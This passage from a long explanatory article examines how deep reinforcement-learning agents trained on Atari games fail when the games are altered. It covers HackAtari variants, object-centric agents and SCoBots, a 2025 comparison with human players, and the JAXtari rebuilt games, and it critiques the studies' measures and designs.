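| Freeway, "stop all cars" | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 19 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
| Frostbite, still ice | 301 → 9 | 290 → 4 | 278 → 28 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |
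| Bank Heist, two banks become police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 1,192 → 0 | 1,154 → 0 | 1,163 → 61 | 720 → 108 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, another maze | 7,225 → 357 | 4,227 → 548 | 6,211 → 294 | 4,583 → 210 | 3,620 → 90 |
| River Raid, restricted firing | 16,186 → 933 | 7,958 → 1,677 | 7,990 → 1,864 | 2,175 → 200 | 2,230 → 2,741 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 | 1,800 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
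| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 732 → 0 | 2,013 → 0 | 293 → 0 | 293 → 0 |

Agents with planes kept nearly all of their advantage over random play in the first five variants and in Pong. In the last seven rows they lost between 44% and 100% of it, about as much as the pixel-based agents did in most of those games. An agent can be given the exact position of every ice block and still have learned to cross only when the ice drifts. Blüml and colleagues also concluded from their own tests that simplifying the image protects against changes in appearance but not against changes in how the game behaves.

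Taking information away can even create a new weakness. In another River Raid variant, the river runs straight and has a constant width. Blüml's pixel-based agents scored 8,104, slightly more than in the original, but the scores of all the masked agents fell from about 7,900 to below 3,000. Masks remove the river from the image, so these agents could play the original well only by learning the river's course during training. When the course changed, they could not see the new banks.

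Pong is the clearest case in which masks helped with a change in behaviour. Among agents trained for 40 million frames, the scores of pixel-based ones fell from 17 to −7 against the Lazy Enemy, while the scores of those with object masks fell only from 18 to 12. Vector agents fell from 19 to −19, so a list of objects did not help. Blüml and colleagues argue that image filters help because each covers only a small area. As the ball arrives, it is close to the agent's own paddle and far from the opponent's, whereas in a vector the opponent's height is as easy to use as the ball's. This can't be the whole explanation, because the pixel-based network has the same kind of filters. Pong also has a plain background, so an object mask removes very little, and it is unclear why that made such a difference.

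### Why SCoBots seem the most robust

SCoBots lost less than 30% of their advantage over random play in nine of the 15 games, compared with six for planes and one for pixel-based PPO among the 14 in the table. This is partly because SCoBots scored lower before the change. They scored 21 in Breakout, where pixel-based PPO scored 391, and 116 in Amidar, where it scored 1,052. In Amidar, Asterix and Star Gunner, the pixel-based agents still scored higher after the change, although they had lost a larger share of their score. In Space Invaders, the pixel-based agents scored higher and lost a smaller share.

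Asterix should probably not count as a success. Random play scored 219 in the original and 2,062 in the Obelix variant, so the variant evidently changes how many points a player earns as well as how the player looks. SCoBots scored four times as much as random play in the original but only twice as much in the variant. The performance change is still +192%, because the formula subtracts the score of random play but does not correct for a game that awards more points for everything.

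The results in Pong and Freeway are more convincing, since SCoBots played both original games about as well as the pixel-based agents did. With the traffic stopped, they were the only agents to cross the road 41 times, once every 3.3 seconds, in both versions of the variant. In Pong their score did not drop. SCoBots in the original study failed without a visible opponent unless researchers had deleted the opponent from their inputs, so the 2025 agents probably had the same correction. If so, their score shows that people can remove a shortcut they already know about, not that an agent given a list of objects will avoid one.

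### Models of what causes what

*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) addresses this limitation. In Pong, an agent given a list of objects can still link the ball to the opponent's paddle, because both are on the list and their heights still match. The paper introduces COMET (Causal Object-centric Model Extraction Tool), which aims to extract causal world models from the internal states of simulated environments. A world model predicts what will happen next, and a causal one does so using a separate rule for what makes each object move.

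For Pong, two of the rules might look like this, with $b$ for the ball's height, $v$ for its vertical speed and $o$ for the opponent's height:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + v_t \qquad\qquad o_{t+1} = f(o_t, b_t)$$

The first rule does not involve the opponent and holds until the ball hits something. The second describes how the opponent follows the ball. The Lazy Enemy variant changes only $f$, so an agent that uses the first rule to predict where the ball will arrive would still be right. An agent that has learned only that $o$ and $b$ usually agree cannot tell which of them it can ignore. The Schema Networks of 2017 relied on a similar idea.

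The argument depends on extracting the right rules. During ordinary play, $o$ predicts $b$ almost as well as the ball's own movement does, so a program that only observes the game could easily include the opponent in the ball's rule by mistake. A program with access to the game's internal state can also move the opponent and check whether the ball's path changes.

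## The 2025 comparison with human players

The 2024 experiments had too few human players to show reliably which variants are easier. In 2025, Delfosse and colleagues ran a larger study. They tested agents on variants of 17 games and recruited people online to play one variant of each of 15 games. They concluded that people adapt to such changes but deep agents do not, which is why their title claims that these agents are "not even close to Human Intelligence".

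### How the study worked

Each participant played one game, in three stages:

1. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes.
2. They played the original game for 15 minutes, which gave a baseline score.
3. They played the variant for 15 minutes.

Judging by a sample page of instructions in the paper's appendix, the researchers also told players how the variant differed from the original.

The paper's main text gives the number of participants as 134, but according to the appendix, the team recruited 160 people and kept the data of 128. The appendix figure is more credible because it comes with an account of recruitment, though the difference hardly matters, since either number means about nine people per game. The exclusion of a fifth of the recruits could matter more. If people who struggled with the variant were more likely to drop out, the remaining group would adapt better than people in general.

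The number of variants in the agents' tests is also inconsistent. The text mentions 30, but the appendix lists 32 by name, so 32 is probably right. This discrepancy and the one in the number of episodes the agents played both look like editing slips, and neither affects the scores for single games.

Peer review might have caught these problems, but the paper seems to have had little. The team posted it in May 2025, and the preprint's public record from January 2026 shows no revision and no journal or conference version. On their project page, Delfosse and colleagues call it a preprint and say they presented it in 2025 at a workshop of the Reinforcement Learning Conference and at the European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning. Workshops usually review papers less strictly than journals do. No other group appears to have repeated the human study or published a detailed reply to it.

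### How far the scores fell

People scored higher on the variant than on the original in 13 of the 15 games. Their scores dipped slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall in each game, 13 or more rises would happen about 0.4% of the time. Practice is a better explanation than chance, because everybody played the variant last.

By contrast, the agents' scores mostly fell. On a poster about the study, Delfosse and colleagues give the fall in each agent's average human-normalised score.

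| Agent | Fall in average human-normalised score |
|---|---|
| MDQN | 1.4 |
| C51 | 1.4 |
| DQN | 1.3 |
| PPO | 1.2 |
| i-DQN | 1.0 |
| IMPALA | 0.5 |
| Binary masks | 0.7 |
| Planes | 0.6 |
| Semantic vector | 0.6 |
| SCoBots | 0.2 |

A fall of 1 equals the whole gap between the human reference, a professional game tester, and random play. Four of the six pixel-based agents lost more than that on average. Agents that started with low scores had less room to fall, since an agent with an average of 0.5 can't fall by 1.4 without playing far worse than random. This partly explains why the SCoBots' fall is so small.

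IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep agents lost more. IMPALA's average in the variants was still above the human reference because its original scores were often many times higher than the professional's. In Breakout, for example, IMPALA lost about three quarters of its score with the red paddle and ball, but its remaining 76 points were still about two and a half times the professional's 30.5.

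IMPALA can score above the human reference on a variant without playing it better than a person would, because the reference comes from the original game. In Freeway, the reference is a professional's 29.6 crossings in moving traffic. With the cars stopped, IMPALA made 35 crossings, a human-normalised score of about 1.2, but the study's participants, who had known the game for half an hour, made 36. A fairer scale would use an expert's score in each variant, but nobody has collected those scores.

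### Why IMPALA might be more robust

Delfosse and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of training explains its robustness in general, not just in Pong. One part of it is the correction for experience from outdated versions of the agent. The copies that play the game, called actors, send records of their play to a central learner, which adjusts the network and gives each recorded action a weight:

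$$\rho = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}\right)$$

Here $\mu(a \mid s)$ is the actor's probability of choosing action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the current network's probability of choosing the same action. If these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, the weight is 0.25, so the record has a quarter of its normal influence. The cap at 1 stops a few unusual records from dominating an update.

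The other two parts of this untested explanation, parallel experience and smoother changes in behaviour, also apply to PPO, which normally learns from several copies of the game and limits the size of each update. If these two were enough to make an agent robust, PPO should have been robust too, but its average fell by 1.2.

The remaining possible explanations for IMPALA's robustness are its correction for outdated records, its larger network, or something about the separate computer and software on which the team evaluated it. It is not obvious why the correction would help, since it keeps learning stable when records arrive late but does not reward the agent for watching the ball instead of the opponent. IMPALA kept most of its score in Pong, Freeway and Space Invaders but lost all of it in Kangaroo, Seaquest and Frostbite, so whatever made it robust in the first three games did not produce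 a general understanding of the games.

### Two variants that people did not find easier

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eating dots and avoiding four ghosts. The variant starts the game in a different maze. Memory editing cannot draw new walls, so this must be one of the game's existing mazes, which a player normally reaches only after clearing earlier ones. The rules stay the same, but knowing where the usual first maze's corridors lead and how to escape ghosts there no longer helps.

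PPO's score fell from slightly above the professional's 6,952 points to 357, little more than the 300 or so that random play earns in the original game. SCoBots scored only 90, which suggests that they got stuck. But people also did clearly worse in the new maze, so by the researchers' definition this variant is not a simplification. The agents may well have memorised routes through the first maze, but the human scores do not rule out difficulty as part of the explanation. The agents and the people differ only in how far their scores fell, and with about nine players it's hard to say how large a fall to expect from a person.

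Bank Heist is harder to judge. The player drives a getaway car through a maze-like town, robbing banks for points while police cars give chase. The variant replaces two of the banks with police cars, which sounds harder, and people scored slightly lower on it. With so few players, the difference could easily be chance, so the fairest reading is that the variant is about as hard as the original.

If so, a small difference in difficulty cannot explain how far the agents' scores fell. PPO and the agents with binary masks or planes scored 0, which means they did not rob the one remaining bank. Even SCoBots kept only 15% of their points.

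In the original game, police cars appear after a robbery. An agent that scores over 1,000 points has therefore often had to reach a bank with police cars around, but never at the start of a game. One possible explanation is that the agents had learned a fixed opening route and could not find another way to a bank when the opening changed. Researchers could test this by letting the agent play normally for a minute before turning two banks into police cars. An agent with a memorised opening should cope much better with the later change.

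Delfosse and colleagues seem to have recognised the problem with the label. Their poster divides the 15 variants into "Strict Simplification" and "No Difficulty Change". Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man are at the far end of the chart, evidently in the second group. That description fits Bank Heist but is too generous for Ms. Pac-Man.

Leaving both games out would not change the overall result much. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, would still have lost more than half its score in at least eight of the other 13 games. If Kangaroo and Seaquest were also left out, because their variants take away most of the agents' usual points, it would still have done so in at least six of 11.

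### Practice, fatigue and skill

The test conditions differed for people and agents. The agents' networks could not change while they played the variant, whereas people could learn for 15 minutes, which is enough time for six complete games of Freeway. A player confused in the first game could work out what had changed and do well in the other five. The players had also read a description of the change, which an agent that receives only images cannot use.

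Giving the agents the same 15 minutes to learn would probably not have helped them much. At 60 frames a second, that is 54,000 frames, or about 13,500 decisions, whereas Farebrother and colleagues gave their DQN agents 50 million frames to continue learning in a busier version of Freeway. But the players' practice time does affect what their scores mean. A high score in the variant might come from skills that people carried over from the original or from learning the variant quickly, and only the first would be zero-shot transfer, which is what the agents were tested on. Scoring each person's first game in the variant separately would give a closer comparison, although with about nine players the result would be noisy.

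The order of the stages is also a problem, because people had already played for 25 to 30 minutes when they started the variant. Tiredness would lower their scores and make the researchers' conclusion too cautious, but practice would raise them and probably mattered more, because the participants were beginners. The table shows this for the four games with hazards removed or frozen. The performance change for people is calculated with the same formula as for the agents.

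| Game | Participants, original | Professional, original | Participants' human-normalised score | Participants' performance change in the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 18 | 29.6 | 0.61 | +97% |
| Frostbite | 1,373 | 4,335 | 0.31 | +478% |
| Kangaroo | 460 | 3,035 | 0.15 | +428% |
| Seaquest | 2,626 | 42,055 | 0.06 | +377% |

Beginners improve fast, so some of these gains would presumably have appeared if people had kept playing the original. A control group that played the original in both 15-minute stages would show how much. But practice can't explain all of the gains. In Freeway, participants went from well below the professional's score to well above it, and another 15 minutes of playing the original is very unlikely to have produced that improvement.

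Practice is a bigger concern for variants that should make no difference to a person, such as the red fighter in Boxing. Suppose a variant is 10% harder than the original, and people improve by 20% between the two stages. Their scores would rise by about 8%, and the variant would look slightly easier than the original. So a small rise in human scores does not prove that a variant is a simplification. It does roughly limit how much harder the variant can be, and a difference within that limit is far too small to explain why all six pixel-based agents went from winning easily in Boxing to losing.

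The agents had played the equivalent of 39 days without a break, and the people had played for half an hour. Somebody who had played Freeway for 39 days might also have developed reflexes that suit moving traffic, and might hesitate the first time the cars stood still, while a beginner would have few habits to unlearn. The Breakout results fit this pattern, since agents with more training did worse when the paddle and ball turned red. To separate the effect of long practice from the difference between people and networks, researchers could save an agent early in training, when it makes about 18 crossings, and compare it with the participants.

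### How the choice of variants affects the averages

HackAtari offers more than 224 variants, and people played 15 of them. The researchers chose games in which agents had failed, which makes sense for testing whether difficulty explains those failures. But because of this choice, the average fall in the table is probably larger than it would be for randomly chosen simplifications. For instance, PPO did no worse in Breakout when all the bricks turned red, and it crossed the road more often than before in one of the two Freeway variants with stopped cars.

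Choosing variants by their results can also exaggerate how much scores drop. If researchers try many variants and keep those with the lowest scores, some of those scores will be low partly by bad luck and would rise in a fresh set of games. This matters for moderate drops, such as PPO's in Space Invaders, but it doesn't explain scores that fell from thousands of points to 0 in several independently trained agents.

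The 2025 abstract claims more than this selection of variants can support. In it, Delfosse and colleagues write that agents "systematically" suffer huge drops in performance on simpler versions of their training tasks. The 2026 *JAXtari* paper, by Delfosse and a partly different group of colleagues, cites the same study for the weaker claim that agents "can fail" when a variant becomes easier for people. The weaker claim is well supported, but the stronger one would need a random sample of variants, or at least a set that the researchers fixed before seeing any agent's scores.

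### What people know before they start

People may also have done well because of what they knew before they saw the game. They could recognize the animal and the cars in Freeway, and they already knew that a parked car would not run them over and that a road without traffic is safe to cross. The agents had to learn from only the pixels on the screen and the score.

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this kind of knowledge helps. They built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then redrew the game in several ways to hide what the objects were, keeping the layout, the goal and the shortest route the same. For each version they recruited 120 people online, told them the controls but not the goal, and gave them up to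 30 minutes. No one played twice, so practice in one version could not help in another.

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders look normal but need a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
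| Pictures mislead: enemies look like sweets or coins, ladders like fire | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks, hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All visual clues about objects removed | 20 | 40 | about nine times the original |

In the original version, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Players of the original had evidently inferred the goal from the pictures, while those without the pictures had to find it by trial and error. General expectations about objects helped even more than knowing what a key is for. Hiding which things were objects, or making similar things look different, slowed people down more than replacing the objects with plain blocks.

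When all the visual clues were removed, people took about 11 times as long, and their movements became almost random. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. Researchers suspect that Atari agents use much the same strategy.

In a simpler game from the same study, 40 people needed just under a minute, or about 3,000 key presses, to finish the version with recognisable pictures. Another 40 took more than twice as long when the pictures had no recognisable meaning. A learning agent that gets extra reward for reaching situations it cannot yet predict took about 4 million actions in either version. It had no prior knowledge of ladders or fire, so making them unrecognisable did not slow it down. This is consistent with the finding that recoloured objects can ruin an agent's score, because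 Dubey and colleagues trained the agent from scratch on each version, whereas the later studies trained an agent on one appearance and tested it on another.

People could still use almost all of this knowledge in the variants they played in 2025. In Kangaroo, the ladders still look like ladders and the joey is still at the top once the monkeys are gone. Players can see this, so they don't need to have learned it from the original game. Some of their advantage over the agents may therefore come from a lifetime of experience with roads, animals and other video games, rather than from learning more in half an hour of play.

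People's prior knowledge does not undermine the claim that current agents cannot do what people can, since that knowledge is part of what makes people capable, and the agents failed regardless of why people succeeded. But the 2025 study cannot show that people learn a game in a better way than the agents do, because people and agents did not start with the same knowledge.

People can also fail when a game they know well changes in a way that goes against what they expect. Dubey and colleagues made a version of their own game with no visual clues, reversed gravity and scrambled controls, and found it extremely hard even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. These changes were far harsher than stopping the cars in Freeway, and they did not simplify the game.

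Combining the two studies would give a fairer test of learning. Researchers could draw the chicken and cars in Freeway as plain blocks, let people learn the game from the score alone, and then stop the car blocks. If people crossed at once, they would have learned from play that only moving blocks are dangerous, or that only contact matters. If they waited beside a stationary block, as PPO seems to wait beside a parked car, much of the human advantage in the original comparison came from recognising a road.

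## Games rebuilt so that their rules can be edited

Redrawing Freeway's chicken and cars as plain blocks would be awkward with HackAtari, because the game file stores their shapes and HackAtari edits only the console's working memory. In 2026 Delfosse and colleagues published JAXtari, a set of 45 Atari games that they rewrote from scratch using JAX, a Python library for programs that run on graphics processors. JAXtari makes such changes much easier and includes plain coloured rectangles to replace the original pictures in every game.

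In a rewritten game, one function computes the next state and the reward from the current state and the agent's action. The state is a list of named values, such as the ball's speed, so researchers no longer have to find out what each memory cell does.

Foley and colleagues had already rewritten Breakout for the same reason in 2018, and Witty and colleagues had done the same with Amidar. JAXtari covers far more games, 45 in all, but 22 of them have no variants yet. Of the 15 games that people played in the 2025 study, JAXtari lacks Boxing, Bowling and Star Gunner, and it has no variants of Amidar, Asterix or River Raid.

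### What a rewrite can change

In Kangaroo, memory editing can change the starting floor, the level, the time limit and the hazards, according to the list of variants in HackAtari's *Modifications*. Memory editing cannot move the ladders, because their positions are not in working memory. JAXtari can centre them, mirror them left to right, add a fourth ladder to each level or draw the ladders as ropes or chains.

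Some of the other changes are less new than Delfosse and colleagues suggest. They count altering rewards and turning bonuses into penalties among JAXtari's additional abilities, but HackAtari could already change rewards. In one of its River Raid variants, the player loses 80 points for shooting a fuel depot instead of earning the usual 20. HackAtari could also replace some pictures, such as the player in Amidar, though presumably only with others already in the game file, whereas JAXtari accepts any picture.

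Rewriting a game can also make it possible to remove elements more cleanly. According to HackAtari's documentation, when all enemies in Seaquest are disabled, projectiles sometimes still appear and kill the player, and the developers have found no fix. People scored much higher in that variant than in the original, so the fault did not ruin it, but it may have lowered some agents' scores. In a rewritten game, a programmer can switch off the rule that creates the projectiles.

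### Why moving a ladder is a better test of memory

An agent that regularly reaches the joey in Kangaroo might look for each ladder, or it might have memorised where on the screen to walk and press up. Mirroring the ladders can show which, because it blocks the memorised route but leaves the goal, rewards and dangers unchanged. Removing the monkeys cannot, because the ladders stay in place and the memorised route still works.

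| Variant | Agent that memorised the route | Agent that looks for ladders |
|---|---|---|
| No monkeys | Should succeed | Should succeed |
| Fourth ladder added | Should succeed | Should succeed |
| Ladders drawn as ropes | Should succeed | May fail to recognise them |
| Ladders mirrored | Should fail | Should succeed |

An agent might also fail with mirrored ladders because the screen looks unfamiliar. The fourth ladder is a control for this, because it changes the screen but leaves the old route open. If an agent succeeds with the fourth ladder but fails with the mirrored ones, it has probably memorised the route.

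This test works only for agents that climb. PPO agents usually stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, so moving the ladders might not affect their scores, which would make them look robust. Researchers would need to test agents that have learned to climb, such as the SCoBots rewarded for approaching the joey, and count rescued joeys instead of points.

### Two places to insert a change

Programmers can change a JAXtari game at two points. An internal change replaces some of the rules or pictures before JAX compiles the game into a program for the graphics processor. A post-step change edits the state after every step of play, without changing the rules.

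Delfosse and colleagues show how to remove Kangaroo's monkeys with either an internal change or a post-step change. The internal change replaces the function that controls the monkeys with one that does nothing and adds no points. The post-step change lets the game apply its normal rules, then uses a few extra lines of code to set the monkeys' states, positions and throwing timers to zero. The internal change runs faster. It is also safer for removing a hazard, because the original rule may already have taken a life from the player or added points before a post-step change takes effect.

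Users can combine several changes. The JaxAtari code first collects any new constants and builds the game with them, then applies the internal changes, and finally adds the post-step changes. By default, it does not allow conflicting changes.

Post-step changes are useful when timing matters, for example to turn two of Bank Heist's banks into police cars only after the agent has played its opening.

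Combining changes can make the result harder to interpret. In one of the paper's examples, the coconuts in Kangaroo become fireballs and get slightly larger. If an agent failed to dodge them, researchers would have to test each change separately to learn whether the new look or the new size was responsible.

### Testing PPO on the rebuilt games

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified JAXtari games and tested them on the variants without further training. The games range from Pong and Breakout to Montezuma's Revenge, in which rewards are very hard to find. They have from four variants (Asteroids) to 25 (Kangaroo). The team trained three agents per game for 10 million steps each, or 40 million frames, a fifth as long as agents were trained in the 2025 study. Each agent then played every variant ten times.

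The main measure was again performance change, but the team now divides by the absolute size of the agent's original advantage over random play. This corrects the sign of the result when an agent does worse than random play in the original game. For example, if an agent scores 10 points less than random play in the original and only 5 less in the variant, it has improved, but the old formula gives −50% where the new one gives +50%.

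Performance fell for most combinations of game and variant, and rarely improved. Changing only the graphics was enough to make pixel-based agents fail in several games, and so was simplifying the game. The paper shows the size of the performance changes, overall and for each game, only in charts, and its text does not discuss which variants the agents improved on.

Delfosse and colleagues also report the absolute performance change, which ignores whether a score rose or fell, so gains and losses don't cancel out. For example, four invented changes of −80, −60, +50 and +70% have a signed average of −5% and an absolute average of 65%. In the experiment, the absolute change stayed well above zero, and the team takes this as a sign that the drops are consistent collapses. But large improvements or chance differences between test games would also produce a high absolute change, so only the signed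 results show that scores mostly fell.

The overall average is hard to interpret because the variants differ so much. Some simplify the game, such as Gravitar with unlimited fuel. Others make it harder, such as Breakout with a small paddle or Beam Rider with most of the screen hidden by fog. And some change only the scoring, for instance by penalising the player for punching monkeys, which lowers a trained agent's score even if it plays as before. Delfosse and colleagues recommend reporting these categories separately.

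The study also had no human players. The 2025 human study included only seven of these 15 games, and people played one variant of each. It is therefore a matter of judgement whether most of the new variants are simplifications.

PPO normally finds almost no reward in Montezuma's Revenge, so there may be nothing to measure. Its advantage over random play is close to zero, which makes even the corrected formula unreliable.

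Unlike the 2025 agents, the new ones also trained without sticky actions. The agent did nothing for up to 30 steps at the start of each game, which added a little variation, but after that the game carried out every action the agent chose. In games with little randomness of their own, an agent could have learned a nearly fixed sequence of moves, which almost any change would disrupt. Repeating the experiment with sticky actions would show how much of the drop comes from such sequences.

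### How closely the rebuilt games match the originals

JAXtari is not an exact copy of the Atari games. Delfosse and colleagues wanted agents to learn much as they do in the ALE, with similar difficulties and scores. Reproducing the console's timing exactly would have slowed the games on a graphics processor and made the rules harder to edit. The rebuilt games therefore generate random numbers and calculate movement differently. They also lack the original difficulty switches.

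The researchers explain that such small differences prevent agents trained in one simulator from playing directly in another. The ALE agents from the 2025 study therefore can't take the moved-ladder test as they are. The test requires training new agents in JAXtari and comparing their scores in JAXtari's original and altered versions of the game.

The team checked the games in four stages:

1. A language model wrote a specification of each game from the ALE's documentation and the original manuals, covering the controls, the rules and the scoring.
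2. A second language model looked for each of these rules in the new code. It also flagged any code that did not correspond to a rule in the specification.
3. People checked the matches. For flagged code, they played the original and the new version side by side to see whether the original behaved in the same way.
4. The team trained PPO agents in both versions and compared how their scores developed.

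In Frostbite, for example, the player can reverse the direction of a row of ice, which normally removes one block from the igloo. The second language model found code that let the player reverse the ice without losing a block once the igloo was complete, a rule missing from the specification. A person confirmed that the original game does the same.

However, the procedure could easily miss a rule that is in neither the manual nor the new code. If the programmers had forgotten the free reversals, the first two stages would have given no reason to look for them. People might have noticed the omission while playing, but they were mainly checking code that the language model had flagged.

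Learning curves are also a loose check. Delfosse and colleagues report that PPO's scores developed similarly in the two versions and ended in the same order of magnitude, but such scores can still differ several-fold. Similar scores also do not show that agents play in the same way, and variants are tested to learn how agents play. The better evidence is that agents found the same shortcuts in both versions of Kangaroo and Bank Heist.

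When researchers use a rebuilt game to study shortcuts, the most important thing to check is whether it keeps the original cue. For Pong, they could run a random player in JAXtari and measure how closely the opponent's height follows the ball's, as they did in the ALE. If it followed the ball's much less closely than in the ALE, agents would have less reason to learn the same shortcut.

JAXtari does not distribute Atari's original artwork, so users have to supply it or play with the coloured rectangles. Two research groups could therefore train agents on games with the same rules but very different screens, so they would need to report which artwork they used.

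### Is this independent confirmation?

The JAXtari results are a useful repetition of the earlier findings, but they are not independent confirmation. Quentin Delfosse, Jannis Blüml and Kristian Kersting co-wrote the 2024 HackAtari paper, the 2025 study and the JAXtari paper. The JAXtari experiment also follows the 2025 procedure and uses nearly the same measure, so any weakness in that procedure or measure would affect it too.

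The games and the agents are new, though, so faulty memory edits, such as the one that leaves stray projectiles in Seaquest, are unlikely to have caused the general pattern of falling scores. The experiment covers only PPO, so it does not help explain why IMPALA was more robust in 2025.

Readers who compare individual results should also check what each variant does. HackAtari can park Freeway's cars at the side of the screen or arrange them to form a tunnel for the player. In JAXtari, the "stop all cars" variant stops them at random with a probability of 0.4, while "static cars" keeps them still after they appear. These are different tests, because some agents in the 2025 study crossed easily or not at all depending on where the cars stood.

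JAXtari's code is public, so other groups can repeat the experiment. Confirmation would be stronger if a group trained its own agents and chose its variants before seeing any scores.

### What faster training makes possible

JAXtari saves time by running thousands of copies of a game on the same graphics processor that trains the agent. In the ALE, the main processor runs the games and must keep sending images to the graphics processor. Delfosse and colleagues measured how long PPO took to train for 100 million steps, or 400 million frames, twice as many as the agents in the 2025 study trained for.

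| Input | Copies of the game | Average training time | Longest training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 2,048 | 32 minutes | Under an hour |
| Objects | 8,192 | 8 minutes | 12 minutes in the appendix; under 17 in the main text |

Training from objects is faster than training from pixels because the program doesn't have to draw the screen. The documentation site, Jaxtari, advertises training "up to 16,000x" faster, but this figure is a poor guide to the speedup in ordinary experiments. With pixels, the rebuilt games ran about five times as fast on average as the fastest ALE versions in the paper's comparison. The rebuilt games ran on one graphics processor, and the ALE versions ran on two large conventional processors.

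At the average speed, one graphics processor could train 40 pixel-based agents in less than a day. That would be enough to train ten agents with each of four network designs on Pong. Testing them against the Lazy Enemy could show whether IMPALA avoided the shortcut because of its larger network. Testing takes far less time than training. The team needed about two hours of processor time to test its agents on the variants, compared with 180 hours for the main training runs.

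Researchers could also study how shortcuts develop over long training. In JAXtari's Seaquest, PPO scored more than 150,000 points after 100 million steps, which took 43 minutes. The PPO agents in the 2025 study averaged 1,836 in the original game and 0 without enemies. Testing the new agent without enemies at several stages of training would show whether it ever learned to deliver divers or only became better at shooting. The agents in the robustness experiment trained with eight copies of each game, so their results do not show whether agents trained at full speed have the same weaknesses. JAXtari's speed also makes it practical to train agents on the variants themselves, but a good score on those variants would then no longer be a zero-shot result.

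## What a fall in score shows

Pong, Boxing, Freeway and Kangaroo are very different games, but in their 2025 paper Delfosse and colleagues draw the same conclusion from all of them, which is that the agents had not learned to choose actions for the right reasons. Their argument has five steps:

1. The variant keeps the intended task.
2. The variant is no harder than the original.
3. An agent that had learned the task would keep its score.
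4. The score fell.
5. So the agent had learned something else.

Each of the four premises fails in at least one game. Kangaroo without monkeys keeps the rescue but removes the points that the agents had learned to collect, so the task stays the same only if it is defined as the rescue. One-armed Boxing seems harder for people too. In Seaquest without enemies, even an agent that had mastered the game would lose the points for shooting them. Against the Lazy Enemy in Pong, IMPALA's score hardly fell. These exceptions don't refute the general finding, but researchers have to check the argument game by game.

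The hardest premise to check is that an agent that had learned the task would keep its score. Simplifying a game rules out only greater difficulty as the cause of a fall, since an easier game can still look unlike anything the network has processed before. People's scores show that a good player can cope with the change, but they don't show that every system that had learned the task would. People could also keep learning during the test.

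Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion leaves open what the agent did learn. Whether it learned a shortcut depends partly on the definition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Its example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used at least three features to tell them apart: shape, location or the number of white pixels, which was lower for the moons. It used location, and its answers were no better than guesses once the shapes appeared elsewhere.

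If a shortcut is any rule that fails after a change to the game, almost any large drop in score reveals one. The word can also mean, more narrowly, a particular cue or habit, which researchers still have to identify. They have a well-supported candidate in Pong but not in Boxing, where all six agents failed with a red fighter and nobody has established why.

### Four explanations for the same drop

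An agent may rely on a cue that the variant makes misleading. To identify such a cue, researchers should change it alone and predict the specific way the agent will fail. Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests in which the suspected cue and the intended one point to different answers. In Pong, for example, one could keep the opponent's paddle 20 pixels above the ball. An agent that copies the opponent would then hold its own paddle about 20 pixels too high, and too low if the opponent stayed below the ball. Mere disruption by the unusual picture would not explain such regular errors. If the policy is readable, as in a SCoBot, researchers can also delete the cue from its inputs and retrain it.

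A second possibility is that the network no longer recognises what is on the screen, although it would otherwise choose the right action. Paired variants can test this. In Pong, the Lazy Enemy could be paired with a variant that has a stationary block next to the score display and an opponent that moves normally. The block makes the picture unfamiliar but leaves the cue intact. If agents fail only against the Lazy Enemy, an unfamiliar picture is not enough to explain the drop. The two variants should differ from the original by about the same amount, which is hard to judge by eye. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a classifier trained to tell two sets of images apart can reveal a difference between them. If the classifier can't distinguish the variant's images from the original's, unfamiliar images are an unlikely cause. Finding a difference proves little, because many detectable differences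 don't affect how an agent plays.

The objects may also look normal but be in an arrangement that the agent's own play never produced, as in Amidar with a few segments already visited. To test for this, researchers can have a person or a different agent play the original game for a minute and then hand over control. If the agent fails from there too, its failure in the variant may have nothing to do with the new rules. Researchers could then train new agents from many different starting positions. If these agents also cope better with the variant, narrow experience was probably at least part of the problem.

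Finally, the agent may play as well as before but earn fewer points. One River Raid variant is almost designed to produce this result, because shooting a fuel depot deducts 80 points instead of adding 20. PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 7,972, a performance change of −51%. If the agents played as before, they shot about 82 depots per game, losing 100 points on each compared with the original scoring. That drop gives no reason to infer that they had relied on a shortcut. Recording where an agent's points come from in the original game would show how much of its score a variant removes.

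These explanations can be true together. The Lazy Enemy makes a cue misleading and also puts the ball and the opponent in unusual positions, so each could cause part of a 33-point drop.

### What retraining on the variant can rule out

Training a new agent on the variant shows whether the points are still within reach. In their 2024 study, Delfosse and colleagues did this with PPO on nine variants, four of which are in the table. The last column is the share of the achievable lead over random play that agents trained on the original game kept:

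$$\text{share} = \frac{s_{\text{original} \to \text{variant}} - r_{\text{variant}}}{s_{\text{variant} \to \text{variant}} - r_{\text{variant}}}$$

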